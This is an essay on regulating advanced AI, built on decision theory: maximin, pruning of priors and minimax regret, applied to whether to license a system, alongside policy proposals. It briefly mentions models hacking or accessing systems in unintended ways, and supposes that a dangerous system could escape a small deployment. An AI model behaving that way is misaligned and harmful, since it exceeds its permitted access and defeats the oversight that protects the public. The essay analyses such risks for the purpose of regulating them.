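The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing AI that greatly exceeds human abilities until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. This puts the burden of proof on developers, but the condition for lifting the ban is that scientists agree on a forecast. In practice, the ban would work rather like maximin with the scientists' priors as the credal set, because one sizeable group of pessimists could keep it in place. Strong tests would presumably be the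 best way to persuade the pessimists.

Under the June executive order, the government can vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The White House does not plan to publish the framework it will use (Forlini, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether developers have to demonstrate anything. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that this amounts to a licensing regime run in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.

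Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. Mascellino describes its four layers as internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have since accepted. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

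A company could meet all of these deadlines without showing that any model is safe. Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord does include one commitment about results, that models should not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An auditor could test that, and the recent incidents suggest that some models would fail. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text leaves open the possibility of writing the commitments into law later.

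Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed that AI companies agree on capability limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Of the four proposals, this is the closest to a demand for demonstrations. It also resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's movable limit, but only if someone other than the developer decides whether the safeguards are adequate, because the limit in their model responds to the regulator's beliefs.

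### Delay, impossible standards and the return of probabilities

One objection to requiring tests is that waiting for them reduces the benefit of a safe system. Suppose a perfect test is available. A regulator with a single prior of 0.5% expects a payoff of 0.5 from licensing at once. If a share g of the benefit remains after the wait, testing first has an expected payoff of 0.995g, so it is better if the wait loses less than about half of the benefit. With a prior of 0.1%, it is better only if the wait loses less than about a tenth. Even fairly optimistic regulators can therefore have good reason to ask for a demonstration, if it is reliable and doesn't take too long. The calculation assumes that nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. If a less careful developer elsewhere would release a similar system anyway, holding this one back achieves much less.

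The standard may also be impossible to meet. How much testing could prove about an AI system is an open question, and if no feasible test meets the standard, demanding demonstrations amounts to a ban. Supporters would then have to defend a ban, including the loss of the benefits AI would have brought. They can reduce this risk by allowing limited trials that produce evidence. Randall, in a 2011 book on precaution that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that regulators should need less evidence of a threat to impose a precaution if the precaution is likely to generate more evidence. By that reasoning, a supervised trial is easier to justify than an indefinite hold. Regulators also need enough skilled staff to review what developers submit, which *Certified Safe* describes as a typical difficulty for approval regulation. Without them, even good evidence might wait years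 for review.

The most fundamental objection is that "safe enough" still depends on probabilities. The bar of 33 is calculated from the top prior and the action threshold, so a regulator who asks for demonstrations because probabilities are unreliable has still chosen both numbers, perhaps without writing them down. Supporters can answer that aviation regulators fixed their figure publicly, before any particular aircraft applied, and that an upper limit on risk is easier to defend than a best estimate. That is a reasonable defence of the threshold, which is a judgement about how much risk to accept, but it doesn't justify the top prior. If the 25% is only some experts' guess, the strength of the tests required from the developer depends on a forecast that nobody can check, even though the regulator would not accept such a forecast as grounds for a licence.

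## The case for discarding priors that predict badly

If a regulator's caution rests on a 25% prior that nobody can justify, one remedy is to keep maximin but *prune* the credal set. Pruning removes the priors that assigned too low a probability to what happened, then applies Bayes' rule to the rest.

The main argument for pruning is that some credal sets can't learn without it. Bradley, in *Coherence, Learning and Invariance*, considers a coin of unknown bias. After h heads in n tosses, each prior in the set puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

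(μ + h) / (μ + ν + n)

where μ and ν are positive numbers that differ from prior to prior. Every one of these priors learns, since its probability approaches the observed frequency as n grows. But some have such large values of μ and ν that they have hardly moved yet, so the range still runs from 0 to 1 after any number of tosses. This failure to narrow is called *belief inertia*. Gong and Meng likewise show that prior-by-prior updating learns nothing, even from very strong data, if it starts with no prior information.

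### How the rules work

*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) gives the example of Kate, who is saving for retirement and asks three experts how likely the economy is to grow, stay level or shrink. Unemployment then rises, which rules out growth.

| Expert | Grow | Stay level | Shrink | Probability given to "no growth" | As a fraction of the highest | Probability of shrinking, after the news |
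| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7/12 | 4/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 2 | 2/12 | 8/12 | 2/12 | 10/12 | 0.91 | 20% |
| 3 | 1/12 | 4/12 | 7/12 | 11/12 | 1 | 64% |

The main pruning rules all follow the same procedure, with a cut-off α between 0 and 1:

1. Find the probability that each prior gave to the evidence.
2. Multiply the highest of these by α.
3. Drop every prior that gave the evidence less than that.
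4. Apply Bayes' rule to each prior that is left.

Setting α to 0 keeps every prior, which is prior-by-prior updating. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives this rule from conditions on preferences. Setting α to 1 keeps only the priors that gave the evidence the highest probability, which is maximum likelihood updating. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive that rule in a similar way in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), and for many credal sets it gives the same result as Dempster's rule. Kovach gives conditions for the whole family of rules and allows α to differ between kinds of evidence.

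If α is 0, Kate listens to all three experts, and her probability that the economy will shrink ranges from 20% to 64%. If α is 0.5, she drops expert 1, but the range stays the same because expert 2 also gives 20%. If α is 1, she keeps only expert 3, who gives 64%. For an investment that loses money if the economy shrinks, Kate's worst case is therefore 64% at all three values of α, because the most pessimistic expert also predicted best. Discarding priors helps a maximin decision-maker only if the priors that make an option look bad are also the ones that predicted badly.

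Pruning the set of priors can't make the licensing regulator more cautious, because the worst case in a smaller set is never worse than the worst case in the original. Refusing a licence has a value of 0 whatever happens, so for any given evidence, pruning can turn a refusal into a licence but not the reverse.

Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, proposes moving every prior toward the best predictors instead of testing priors one by one. The rule mixes each prior with the best predictors, which get weight w, and then applies Bayes' rule. In Cheng's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, black or yellow in unknown proportion, and someone learns that a drawn ball is not yellow. If they keep every prior, the probability that the ball is red ranges from 1/3 to 1. Maximum likelihood updating makes it 1/3, because it keeps only the prior that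 the urn has no yellow balls. With w at 1/2, the range is 1/3 to 1/2. Kovach points out that Cheng's rule can drop a prior that predicted better than one it keeps.

*Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill 2022) makes the strictness of the test depend on the stakes. The decision-maker holds a nested family of credal sets, with larger sets for decisions that demand more confidence, and each set has its own cut-off. Suppose an investor knows nothing about a new drug, and then 75 of 100 patients recover after taking it. Keeping every prior leaves the investor as ignorant as before, while maximum likelihood updating puts the chance of recovery at exactly 75%. If each prior is certain of one recovery rate, an α of 0.1 keeps rates from about 65% to 83%. Under Hill's rule, the investor could use roughly this range for a moderate investment and a wider one for a bigger investment. When the stakes are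 very high, they may act as if they had kept every prior. A regulator who accepted Hill's reasoning would therefore discard the fewest priors when deciding about a possible catastrophe.

### Dropped priors can come back

Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, show how the cut-off works as data accumulate. In their example, someone wants to know whether one ball in an urn is black. The urn's other four balls change between draws in ways nobody understands. The prior for black is exactly 1/2, and the rival theories differ only in what they assume about the changing balls.

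After five draws, three of them black, an α of 0.1 leaves a posterior range of about 0.4 to 0.8. With an α of 0.001, the range widens between 5 and 20 draws, even though the share of black balls stays at three in five. This happens because, under an extreme theory, more draws in the same proportion are stronger evidence about the fixed ball. For example, if someone assumes that three of the four changing balls were white every time, six black balls in ten draws are stronger evidence that the fixed ball is black than three in five. With enough draws, the extreme theories fail the test and the range narrows.

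Epstein and Schneider repeat the test on the whole record after every draw, so a theory they dropped earlier can return. A regulator's discarded priors can return in the same way. Suppose the credal set runs from 0.1% to 99%, α is 0.1, and independent forecasters are each wrong 10% of the time, like the weaker forecaster in the licensing case. If the first two forecasters give reassuring forecasts, the test removes every prior above about 91%. If a third then raises an alarm, a test on all three forecasts brings back the 99% prior, and the highest posterior is about 92%.

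A regulator who had removed those priors permanently would have a highest posterior of about 53%. If the alarm had come first, the same regulator would have reached 92%, because no prior would have failed at any stage. Kovach calls this a primacy effect and shows that, among rules applied in stages, only the one that keeps every prior is sure to avoid it. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) draws a related distinction between carrying an old set forward prior by prior and building a new set from the current evidence. It seems hard to defend a licensing decision that depends on the order in which the evidence arrived, so a regulator who prunes should keep the old priors and test them again each time.

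### Why pruning doesn't remove the 25% prior

In the licensing case, the two ends of the credal set give a reassuring forecast from the weaker forecaster these probabilities:

25% prior: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70  
0.1% prior: 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.899

The ratio is 0.78, so an α of 0.1 or even 0.5 leaves the 25% prior in the set. A second independent reassurance lowers the ratio only to 0.754, and further ones never take it below 0.75. For a pessimistic prior p and an optimistic prior q, the lowest ratio that any amount of reassurance can produce is

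(1 − p) / (1 − q)

Someone with a 25% prior that the system is unsafe expects even a perfect forecaster to be reassuring three times in four, so a long run of reassuring forecasts isn't strong evidence against that prior.

Updating the 25% prior by Bayes' rule has a much larger effect than pruning. Two reassuring forecasts lower it to about 0.4%, below the 1% action threshold, so the regulator grants the licence whether or not it prunes. After only one, the regulator holds off, and pruning changes that only if α is above about 0.93. An α of 0.8 would remove the 25% prior but keep priors up to about 22.6%, and one weak forecast cannot bring the highest of these below the threshold.

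The table gives the same calculation for more pessimistic priors, compared with the 0.1% prior.

| Pessimistic prior | Lowest ratio that reassurance can produce | Can an α of 0.1 remove it? | Weak reassurances needed to lower it below 1% by Bayes' rule alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.751 | No | 2 |
| 50% | 0.501 | No | 3 |
| 90% | 0.1001 | No, but only just | 4 |
| 99% | 0.010 | Yes, after 2 | 5 |
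| 100% | 0 | Yes, after 2 | No number is enough |

Pruning does have an effect in the bottom two rows. A regulator whose set includes every prior from 0.1% to 100% can never license the system under prior-by-prior updating, but with an α of 0.1, four independent reassurances are enough. Pruning therefore overcomes the most extreme form of insensitivity by capping the set at roughly 1 − α, here 90%, so choosing α amounts to choosing the top prior. Someone who thinks 90% is a reasonable cap could have left out the higher priors from the start.

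Alarms have a much stronger effect on the optimistic priors. Two alarms from independent weak forecasters have a probability of 0.21 under the 25% prior but only about 0.011 under the 0.1% prior. The ratio is 0.05, so an α of 0.1 removes every prior below about 1.4%, including the 0.1% prior. Strong signs of catastrophe can discredit a very low prior, whereas no amount of reassurance can discredit a prior of 25%. Removing the low priors makes no difference to a maximin regulator, however, because the lowest prior in the set never affected its decision.

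Weighting the priors instead of using a cut-off would make little difference. A regulator who started with equal trust in the 25% and 0.1% priors and updated by Bayes' rule would still have about 43% trust in the 25% prior after any long run of reassurances.

### Where pruning works

Pruning is much more powerful when the priors concern a chance that applies many times. In the earlier containment example, where each prior assigns one fixed chance of catastrophe, each clean test multiplies the likelihood of the 25% prior relative to the 0.1% prior by about 0.75, so the ratio falls toward zero. With an α of 0.1, nine clean tests remove the 25% prior. The regulator also has to remove less pessimistic priors before it can license a new system, and removing every prior of 1% or more takes 255 clean tests.

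In this example the evidence has its effect entirely through pruning, whereas forecasts about a single system, with a top prior of 25%, have their effect entirely through Bayes' rule. Pruning could therefore answer the version of Savage's complaint in which a planner ignores a trial of a thousand patients, but it helps far less against the complaint that a regulator ignores forecasts about one new AI system.

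### Whether the cut-off is arbitrary

The rules don't determine α, and in the drug example a lower α would keep a wider range of recovery rates. Defenders can reply that statisticians face the same choice with significance levels. Epstein and Schneider note that when each prior puts all its probability on one value of the unknown quantity, α corresponds to a standard likelihood-ratio test with a critical value of −2 log α. In large samples, the test with an α of 0.1 rejects a true value about 3% of the time, and an α of about 0.15 corresponds to the usual 5% test.

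They also prove that, under certain conditions, α affects only how fast the decision-maker learns. If there are finitely many possible values, the data are enough to distinguish them, and every prior that gives the true value a positive probability gives it at least some fixed minimum, then every posterior eventually concentrates on the true value for any α above 0. This result depends on their test. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* (2016) constructs a different test, with a "stubbornness" parameter that determines how much disagreement remains in the limit. Their result also concerns the long run, so it offers little help to a regulator who must decide about one system this year.

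Hill reviews a few experiments on how people update. One, by Bland and Rosokha, found support for a moderate cut-off among people who were not ordinary Bayesians, and little support for either extreme. But the experiments used small or medium bets, and they show how people update rather than how a regulator should.

A badly chosen α can also lead to a certain loss. In an example that Bradley credits to Marco Cattaneo, a ticket is drawn from lottery A if a fair coin lands heads and from lottery B if it lands tails. Lottery A is fair, but nobody knows anything about lottery B except that it has the same number of tickets. Suppose each has 100 tickets and α is 0.1. Before the toss, the bettor pays 49 cents for a slip worth $1 if the coin lands heads. Someone then announces the winning number. Whichever number it is, pruning drops every prior that gave it less than about a 9% chance in lottery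 B. Under each remaining prior, the probability that the ticket came from lottery B is at least 90%, so the bettor pays 90 cents for a slip worth $1 if the coin landed tails. Together, the two slips cost $1.39 and pay exactly $1 whichever way the coin landed.

An α below 0.01 would avoid the loss here. Bradley suspects that a small enough α would always avoid such losses when the number of possible results is finite, but leaves the question open. But a very small α removes very few priors, so a regulator who uses one to avoid these losses is less able to learn.

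### Over-reaction to a single signal

Maximum likelihood updating is too extreme for licensing. Suppose a nearly useless forecaster gives reassurances for 51% of safe systems and 50% of catastrophic ones. A reassurance is very slightly more probable under the 0.1% prior than under any other prior in the set, so the rule drops all the others and the regulator grants the licence. With the weaker forecaster from the licensing case, the regulator's probability of catastrophe would be about 0.01% after a reassurance and 75% after an alarm. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (Suleymanov, 2025) uses a variant of the rule to explain common mistakes, such as neglecting base rates, so it gives a regulator who wants to avoid those mistakes no reason to adopt the rule.

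Heyen (2017) argues in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating* that using a lower α only makes the problem rarer. Two urns each contain one black ball, one white ball and a third that is either black or white. A fair coin decided the third ball's colour in the first urn. Nobody knows how it was chosen in the second, and the credal set contains every probability from 0 to 1 that it is black. Before any draws, a maximin bettor puts the worst-case chance of drawing black at 1/2 for the first urn and 1/3 for the second, and so prefers to bet on black from the first.

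The bettor then sees one black ball drawn from each urn and replaced. For the first urn, the chance of black rises to 5/9. For the second, an α of 0.8 drops every prior that gave less than 60% to the third ball being black, and the worst-case chance rises to 7/12, which is higher. The bettor now prefers the urn they know less about, even though both gave the same evidence. Any α below 3/4 would prevent this after one draw, but Heyen proves that for every α above 0, some similar urn and sequence of draws produces the same kind of reversal.

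This happens because a wider credal set can contain bolder priors, which raise the standard the others must meet. The containment example has the same flaw. With a set from 0.5% to 25%, the regulator needs 458 clean tests to remove every prior of 1% or more. Extending the set down to 0.1% reduces this to 255. A regulator that admits more uncertainty therefore grants the licence sooner, even though the method is supposed to be cautious.

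### Whether data can count against a prior

Some would object to pruning on principle, because a prior is an opinion and not a hypothesis about the world. Someone who gives a system a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe is not proved wrong if the system turns out to be safe. Defenders of pruning can answer that we rightly lose confidence in forecasters who keep giving low probabilities to what happens, as Kate might with expert 1. That answer is convincing if the forecaster has made many predictions, or if each prior stands for a definite claim about the chance of a repeated event. For a single prediction of 25%, the objection seems right, since the ratio of 0.75 is only weak evidence against the prior.

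The data also can't settle some disagreements. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes models in which data bear directly on only some of the unknown quantities. Bayes' rule revises opinions about these quantities, but not opinions about what follows from them. Suppose two experts both give a system a 90% chance of passing a safety test. One thinks that a system that passes has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in use, and the other thinks 25%. When the system passes, both have predicted equally well, so no α would discard one expert's prior and keep the other's, and Bayes' rule leaves their estimates of the risk at 0.1% and 25%. Only evidence about how test results carry over to use could settle their disagreement.

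Pruning could even favour the wrong theory about a forecaster. Suppose the regulator is unsure whether its only forecaster works as described or is broken and calls every system safe. A run of reassurances is more probable if the forecaster is broken, because a working one would give a false alarm about a safe system 10% of the time. With an α of 0.1, the regulator would discard the theory that the forecaster works after 22 reassurances in a row, and would then believe that none of them was evidence of safety.

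Another weakness of α is that it compares priors only with one another, so the best of them stays even if all of them predicted terribly. Hill quotes a Goldman Sachs executive who said in 2007 that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Hill's rule can instead set an absolute standard. If every prior in a small set fails it, the decision-maker falls back on a larger set and so becomes less certain after a surprise.

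Heyen advises leaving out, from the start, any prior that puts all its probability on one answer, since evidence can't change it, and keeping all the others. Bradley describes a similar remedy for the coin, an upper limit on μ + ν. With a limit of 2, a coin that lands heads 75 times in 100 has a range of about 74% to 75%, without any prior being dropped afterwards. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that belief inertia is not a problem for a large class of credal sets. For the containment tests, the remedy means using priors like the earlier one split between 0.1% and 49.9%. It doesn't help with forecasts about a single system, because evidence can already change the 25% prior there, and the regulator still needs a reason to include or exclude it.

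## The case for minimising regret instead

A regulator could keep the full set of priors and change how it measures the worst case. The *regret* of a choice is the difference between its payoff and that of the best choice available in the same circumstances. *Minimax regret*, the remedy Savage proposed, selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest. This is still a worst-case rule, but it counts missed benefits as well as harms. Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, describes the option it selects as "uniformly nearest to optimal".

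### Regret in the licensing case

Holding pays 0 whether or not the system is safe, but a regulator that holds back a safe system misses a payoff of 1.

| | Regret if the system is safe | Regret if it is catastrophic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold | 1 | 0 |
| License | 0 | 99 |

Suppose the regulator treats every probability of catastrophe from 0 to 100% as live. A maximin regulator would then gain nothing from any forecast. A regulator that minimises regret has two mistakes to balance. Suppose it can license a share s of the system's intended use, and that benefits and harms are both proportional to the share. The regret is then

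1 − s if the system is safe  
99s if it is catastrophic

Raising s lowers one figure and raises the other, so the best share makes them equal. That share is 1%, and its largest regret is 0.99. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) gives the general formula, which divides the largest regret from holding by the sum of the largest regrets from holding and from licensing. Here that is 1/(1 + 99). The result matches the 1% action threshold because both depend on the same ratio of benefit to harm.

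Now add the weaker forecaster, who reassures about 90% of safe systems and 10% of catastrophic ones. If the regulator licenses a share a after a reassurance and nothing after an alarm, its regret is

1 − 0.9a if the system is safe  
0.1 × 99 × a = 9.9a if it is catastrophic

These are equal when a is about 9.3%, and the largest regret is then about 0.917. The forecast lowers the largest regret by about 0.07, so it has some value. With the better forecaster, who gives a false reassurance for only 2% of catastrophic systems, the regulator licenses about 35% of the time after a reassurance, and its largest regret is about 0.69.

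Several weak forecasts with independent errors can justify a full licence, even though the regulator has not excluded any prior.

| Independent weak forecasters | Share licensed if all of them reassure | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 9.3% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.26 |

(With three forecasters, the regulator also licenses about 6% if two reassure and one raises an alarm.)

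Minimax regret is restrictive in this case. Without a forecast, it allows only a hundredth of the system's use, and if the loss from a catastrophe were 9,999, it would allow only a ten-thousandth. Its advantage over maximin is that the share it allows grows as the evidence gets stronger.

### When the only options are a full licence or none

Suppose the law allows only full licences and refusals, and the regulator can't choose between them at random. Licensing after a reassurance from the weaker forecaster has a regret of 0.1 if the system is safe and 9.9 if it is catastrophic. Holding has a regret of at most 1, so the regulator holds whatever the forecast is, and the forecast again has no value.

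The better forecaster doesn't help either, since the regret in the catastrophic case is still 1.98. A forecast has value only if its rate of false reassurance is below 1/99, or about 1%. Maximin with a top prior of 25% allowed a rate of up to 2.7%, so minimax regret with unlimited priors is more demanding here.

This happens because a catastrophic system would do far more harm than delay. If delay could be just as catastrophic, even a weak forecast would matter. In the earlier case, for example, a catastrophic system and a catastrophic delay each caused a loss of 99, so every plan tied under maximin. When both catastrophes are coming, the regulator's choice makes no difference, so every option has a regret of 0 and that situation doesn't affect the comparison.

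The largest regret is then 99 for always licensing and 100 for always holding. Licensing only after a reassurance from the weaker forecaster cuts it to 10, without partial licences. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, gives a reason to prefer minimax regret: it guards against states in which the decision has a large effect, whereas maximin guards against states in which outcomes are very bad, whether or not the decision affects them.

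### Partial and staged deployment

When the stakes are lopsided, weak evidence is useful because it can justify a partial licence. *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) proposes a similar scheme for medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) either approves a new drug or rejects it. A mistaken rejection is usually permanent, because patients stop using the drug and nobody collects further data. Manski would let firms sell limited quantities during trials, with a limit that changes as evidence accumulates. The trials would also run longer, so that they could measure, for example, heart attacks and length of life instead of cholesterol.

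Partial approval can also be attractive when no new evidence is expected. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, models a regulator whom the press, patients' groups and legislators will judge once a product's true quality is known. If the regulator can only approve or reject, it approves everything or blocks everything, depending on which mistake would bring more criticism. If it can approve in part, it does so to limit its worst mistake. When firms can produce costly evidence that they can't fabricate, the regulator does better still by varying the extent of approval with the evidence. Malladi uses the model to explain support for regulatory sandboxes even where they do little to speed up learning.

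All of this depends on a partial licence limiting the harm. It usually does with drugs, since someone who doesn't take a drug can't suffer its side effects. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that payoffs are proportional to the share of people treated if treating some has no effect on others. A dangerous AI system might not meet that condition. If it could escape from a small deployment and do the full damage, licensing 9.3% of its use after a weak reassurance would have a regret of 9.9 in the catastrophic case, almost ten times the largest regret from holding. After this forecast, a partial licence can be better than holding only if it caps the loss below 10.

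A well-designed trial might do better than licensing a proportional share. The trial licence described earlier gains 0.2 if the system is safe and loses 2 if it is not, keeping a fifth of the benefit and about a fiftieth of the harm. If it is granted after a weak reassurance, the largest regret is 0.82, compared with 0.917 for the best proportional share. Developers and regulators therefore have more to gain from limiting the harm small deployments can do if they fail than from calculating the exact share to license.

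A regulator that can't contain the harm could draw lots instead, with a 9.3% chance of a full licence. The average regret is the same, but few officials would want to defend a lottery over a possible catastrophe. Manski reports that people object even to ordinary partial treatment, because giving identical patients different treatments seems to violate equal treatment. He replies that every patient has the same chance of each treatment beforehand.

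### What data can and cannot settle

The rule's best results come from choices between two treatments or policies. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, applied it to planners with data from a randomised experiment. In common trial designs, choosing the treatment with the better average result comes close to minimising the largest regret. Stoye shows that this choice is exactly optimal when both groups are the same size and outcomes are either success or failure. A planner who minimises regret would therefore adopt the new treatment that cured 990 of 1,000 patients, which the maximin planner rejected.

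*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) extends this to cases where the data bear only indirectly on the decision, and applies the method to a school-building programme in Burkina Faso. The government had scored 293 villages and built schools in the 132 it selected. The decision was whether to build schools in the best-scoring fifth of the villages it had passed over as well. Enrolment data from villages on both sides of the cut-off show the effect of a school only for villages near the cut-off. Under plausible assumptions about how quickly the effect could change with the score, the rule is not to build.

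In other cases no amount of data can show which policy is better. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every plan, however eccentric, is then undominated, meaning that no other plan does at least as well in every state and better in some. The planner therefore can't narrow the choice by ruling out dominated plans and needs a rule such as minimax regret, though that rule may not give a unique answer.

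Their main example again concerns an official who must rely on estimates from other countries. Let D be the most by which the policy's effect at home could differ from its effect in the most similar country, and let σ be the standard error of the estimate from that country. The threshold is

D = √(π/2) × σ, or about 1.25σ

If D is smaller than this, the only best plan is to adopt the policy when a weighted sum of the estimates is positive. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that if D is larger, infinitely many plans are equally good. After at least some results, each of these plans adopts the policy for only part of the population or decides by lot, so none of them is a simple cut-off.

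Data from abroad can't determine the policy's effect at home. Suppose the policy has no effect in any of the other countries. Its effect at home could still be as high as D or as low as −D, and the official would be equally likely to see any given set of estimates in either case. If a plan adopts the policy for an average share q of the population, its regret is D(1 − q) when the effect is D and Dq when the effect is −D. At least one of these is D/2 or more, so no plan can have a largest regret below D/2. Once σ is below about 0.8D, the best plans reach this limit, so extra precision can't lower the largest regret any further.

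In an example that Montiel Olea and colleagues take from an earlier empirical study, D is 18.75 and the standard error σ is 3.9. The largest regret is about 9.4, and it would be the same even if the standard error were 14.9. Plans that minimise the largest regret can also differ. After an estimate of 19, one plan is to adopt the policy for everyone, and another is to adopt it for about 91% of people. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the plan that uses partial adoption least often, which also has lower regret in most of the less extreme cases.

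Stoye finds a similar limit for trials that cover only part of the population, for instance because only volunteers took part. If a trial can cover a share r of the population, the largest regret cannot fall below (1 − r)/2, and the best plan reaches that minimum with a finite number of observations. If r is a half or less, one observation is enough. If r might be arbitrarily close to zero, the best plan ignores the data, as a maximin planner would.

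Safety tests on AI systems may face the same limit, with the gap between a system's risk in a test and its risk in use corresponding to D. Past a certain point, only tests that resemble real use more closely can lower the largest regret.

### Useful evidence that the rule neglects

Minimax regret doesn't always escape Savage's complaint about ignoring evidence, although he thought it did. *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani, 1992) proves that for any decision with at least three possible states, there is an experiment for which the minimax rule is as pessimistic as Savage feared, whether applied to regret or to payoffs.

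The licensing case shows how this can happen. Suppose a catastrophic system has either an obvious flaw or a hidden one, and a test catches every obvious flaw but passes all safe systems and all those with hidden flaws. A regulator with a single prior of 1.4% for an obvious flaw and 0.1% for a hidden one would hold the system back without the test, and would value the test at about 0.89. But a system that passes could be safe or have a hidden flaw, so a regulator with unlimited priors who minimises regret licenses 1% of it. That regulator's largest regret is 0.99, the same as without the test.

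Sadler (2012), in *Minimax and the Value of Information*, defends minimax regret by pointing out that there is always some experiment, even if only a hypothetical one, that someone who minimises regret would pay for. Under maximin, in some cases no experiment has any value. In the example, the regret-minimising regulator would value a test that could detect hidden flaws. Sadler adds that people with single priors also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments. Parmigiani's result thus shows that minimax regret can lead someone to ignore useful evidence, but not that it is as insensitive to evidence as maximin.

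Regret can also give people a reason to avoid finding out how their decisions turned out. A regulator that holds a system back may never learn whether it was safe. Bonanno (2022), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, extends the rule to people who might not learn the true state afterwards and finds that they prefer less information to more. A public body can avoid this by counting a missed benefit as a loss whether or not anyone discovers it.

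### Options that nobody would choose

Because each option's regret is measured against the best option available, adding an option can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose again that the regulator has no forecast and can grant only full licences. The largest regret is 1 for holding and 99 for licensing, so the regulator holds. The developer then proposes immediately releasing a far more powerful version, a reckless option that would gain 200 if the system is safe and lose 10,000 if it is not.

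| | Regret if safe | Regret if catastrophic | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| License | 199 | 99 | 199 |
| Release the powerful version | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The regulator now grants the original licence, although it has learned nothing about the system and would never choose the new option. Under maximin, the regulator would still withhold the licence. This is a serious weakness in a rule for regulators, because developers have an incentive to make extravagant proposals. A regulator could decide beforehand which options to consider, but minimax regret provides no basis for choosing them.

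### Changing the plan once the evidence arrives

The list of options also changes over time as some lapse. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) illustrates this with a student who has an exam in two days. The following payoffs fit the paper's conditions.

| Plan | Payoff if the exam is hard | Payoff if it is easy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study both days | 5 | 0 |
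| Play, then study | 2 | 2 |
| Play both days | 1 | 4 |

On the first day, "play, then study" has a largest regret of 3 and the other plans have 4, so the student plays. By the second day, the student can no longer study on both days. If the student compares only the two remaining plans, studying has a largest regret of 2 and playing has 1, so the student plays again instead of studying as planned. If the student still counts the lost chance to study on both days, studying has 3 and playing has 4, so the student keeps to the plan. Halpern and Leung prove that counting lost options always prevents such reversals if no new information arrives. If information does arrive, the set of priors must also meet a condition similar to rectangularity, and this condition often fails in practice.

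In the licensing case, the regulator planned to license 9.3% after a weak reassurance. But both states are still possible once the reassurance arrives, and a regulator that puts no limit on the priors still faces regrets of 1 and 99. If it applies minimax regret again at that point, it licenses 1%, as it would after an alarm. The forecast therefore has value only to a regulator that commits to the plan in advance. Manski suggests reapplying minimax regret in each period with the information then available, but with no limit on the priors, no fallible forecast would move the share from 1%.

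Limiting the priors can solve this problem, depending on how the regulator measures regret. Halpern and Leung compare each plan with the best choice for someone who knew the true state, and then average the regret under each prior. By this measure, a regulator whose priors run from 0.1% to 25% licenses 1% without a forecast. If it starts afresh after a forecast, it still licenses 1% whatever the result, because the updated range always includes the 1% threshold.

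The regulator can instead treat each probability of catastrophe as a state in Manski's formula and compare each choice with the best one for that probability. It then licenses a 3.6% share without a forecast. A weak reassurance lowers the range of probabilities to between about 0.01% and 3.6%, and the regulator licenses about 28%. After an alarm it licenses about 0.1%. The two shares licensed after a forecast are close to the 33% and 0% it would have planned in advance, so even a regulator that can't commit to a plan can use the forecast.

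## Which pessimistic priors belong in the set

A forecast is more useful under both maximin and minimax regret when the priors are bounded. The licensing case took its bounds, 0.1% and 25%, from two groups of experts, but only to set a scale. A regulator defending these bounds would need a reason to exclude a 99% prior before seeing any evidence about the system. Pruning can't provide that reason, because it removes priors only after evidence arrives.

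### A coin that nobody can learn about

The most cautious choice is to include every prior in the set. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines the consequences using an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a coin of unknown bias lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips. Most people would then put the probability of heads on the next flip close to 1/2, but someone who began with every prior would still have a range from 0 to 1.

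This is belief inertia. The formula given earlier for the probability of heads, (μ + h)/(μ + ν + n), works as if the person had already seen μ imaginary heads and ν imaginary tails before the h heads in n real flips. (Each such prior is a beta distribution, a curve that spreads a person's confidence over the coin's possible biases.)

Joyce mentions a possible repair, without endorsing it. It leaves out priors that start very close to 0 or 1, and also any that rule out a whole range of biases in advance. Vallinder proves that this doesn't restore learning. Suppose every prior must start between 10% and 90%. To find one that still gives heads 85% after the 1,000 flips, solve

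(μ + 500) / (μ + ν + 1,000) = 0.85

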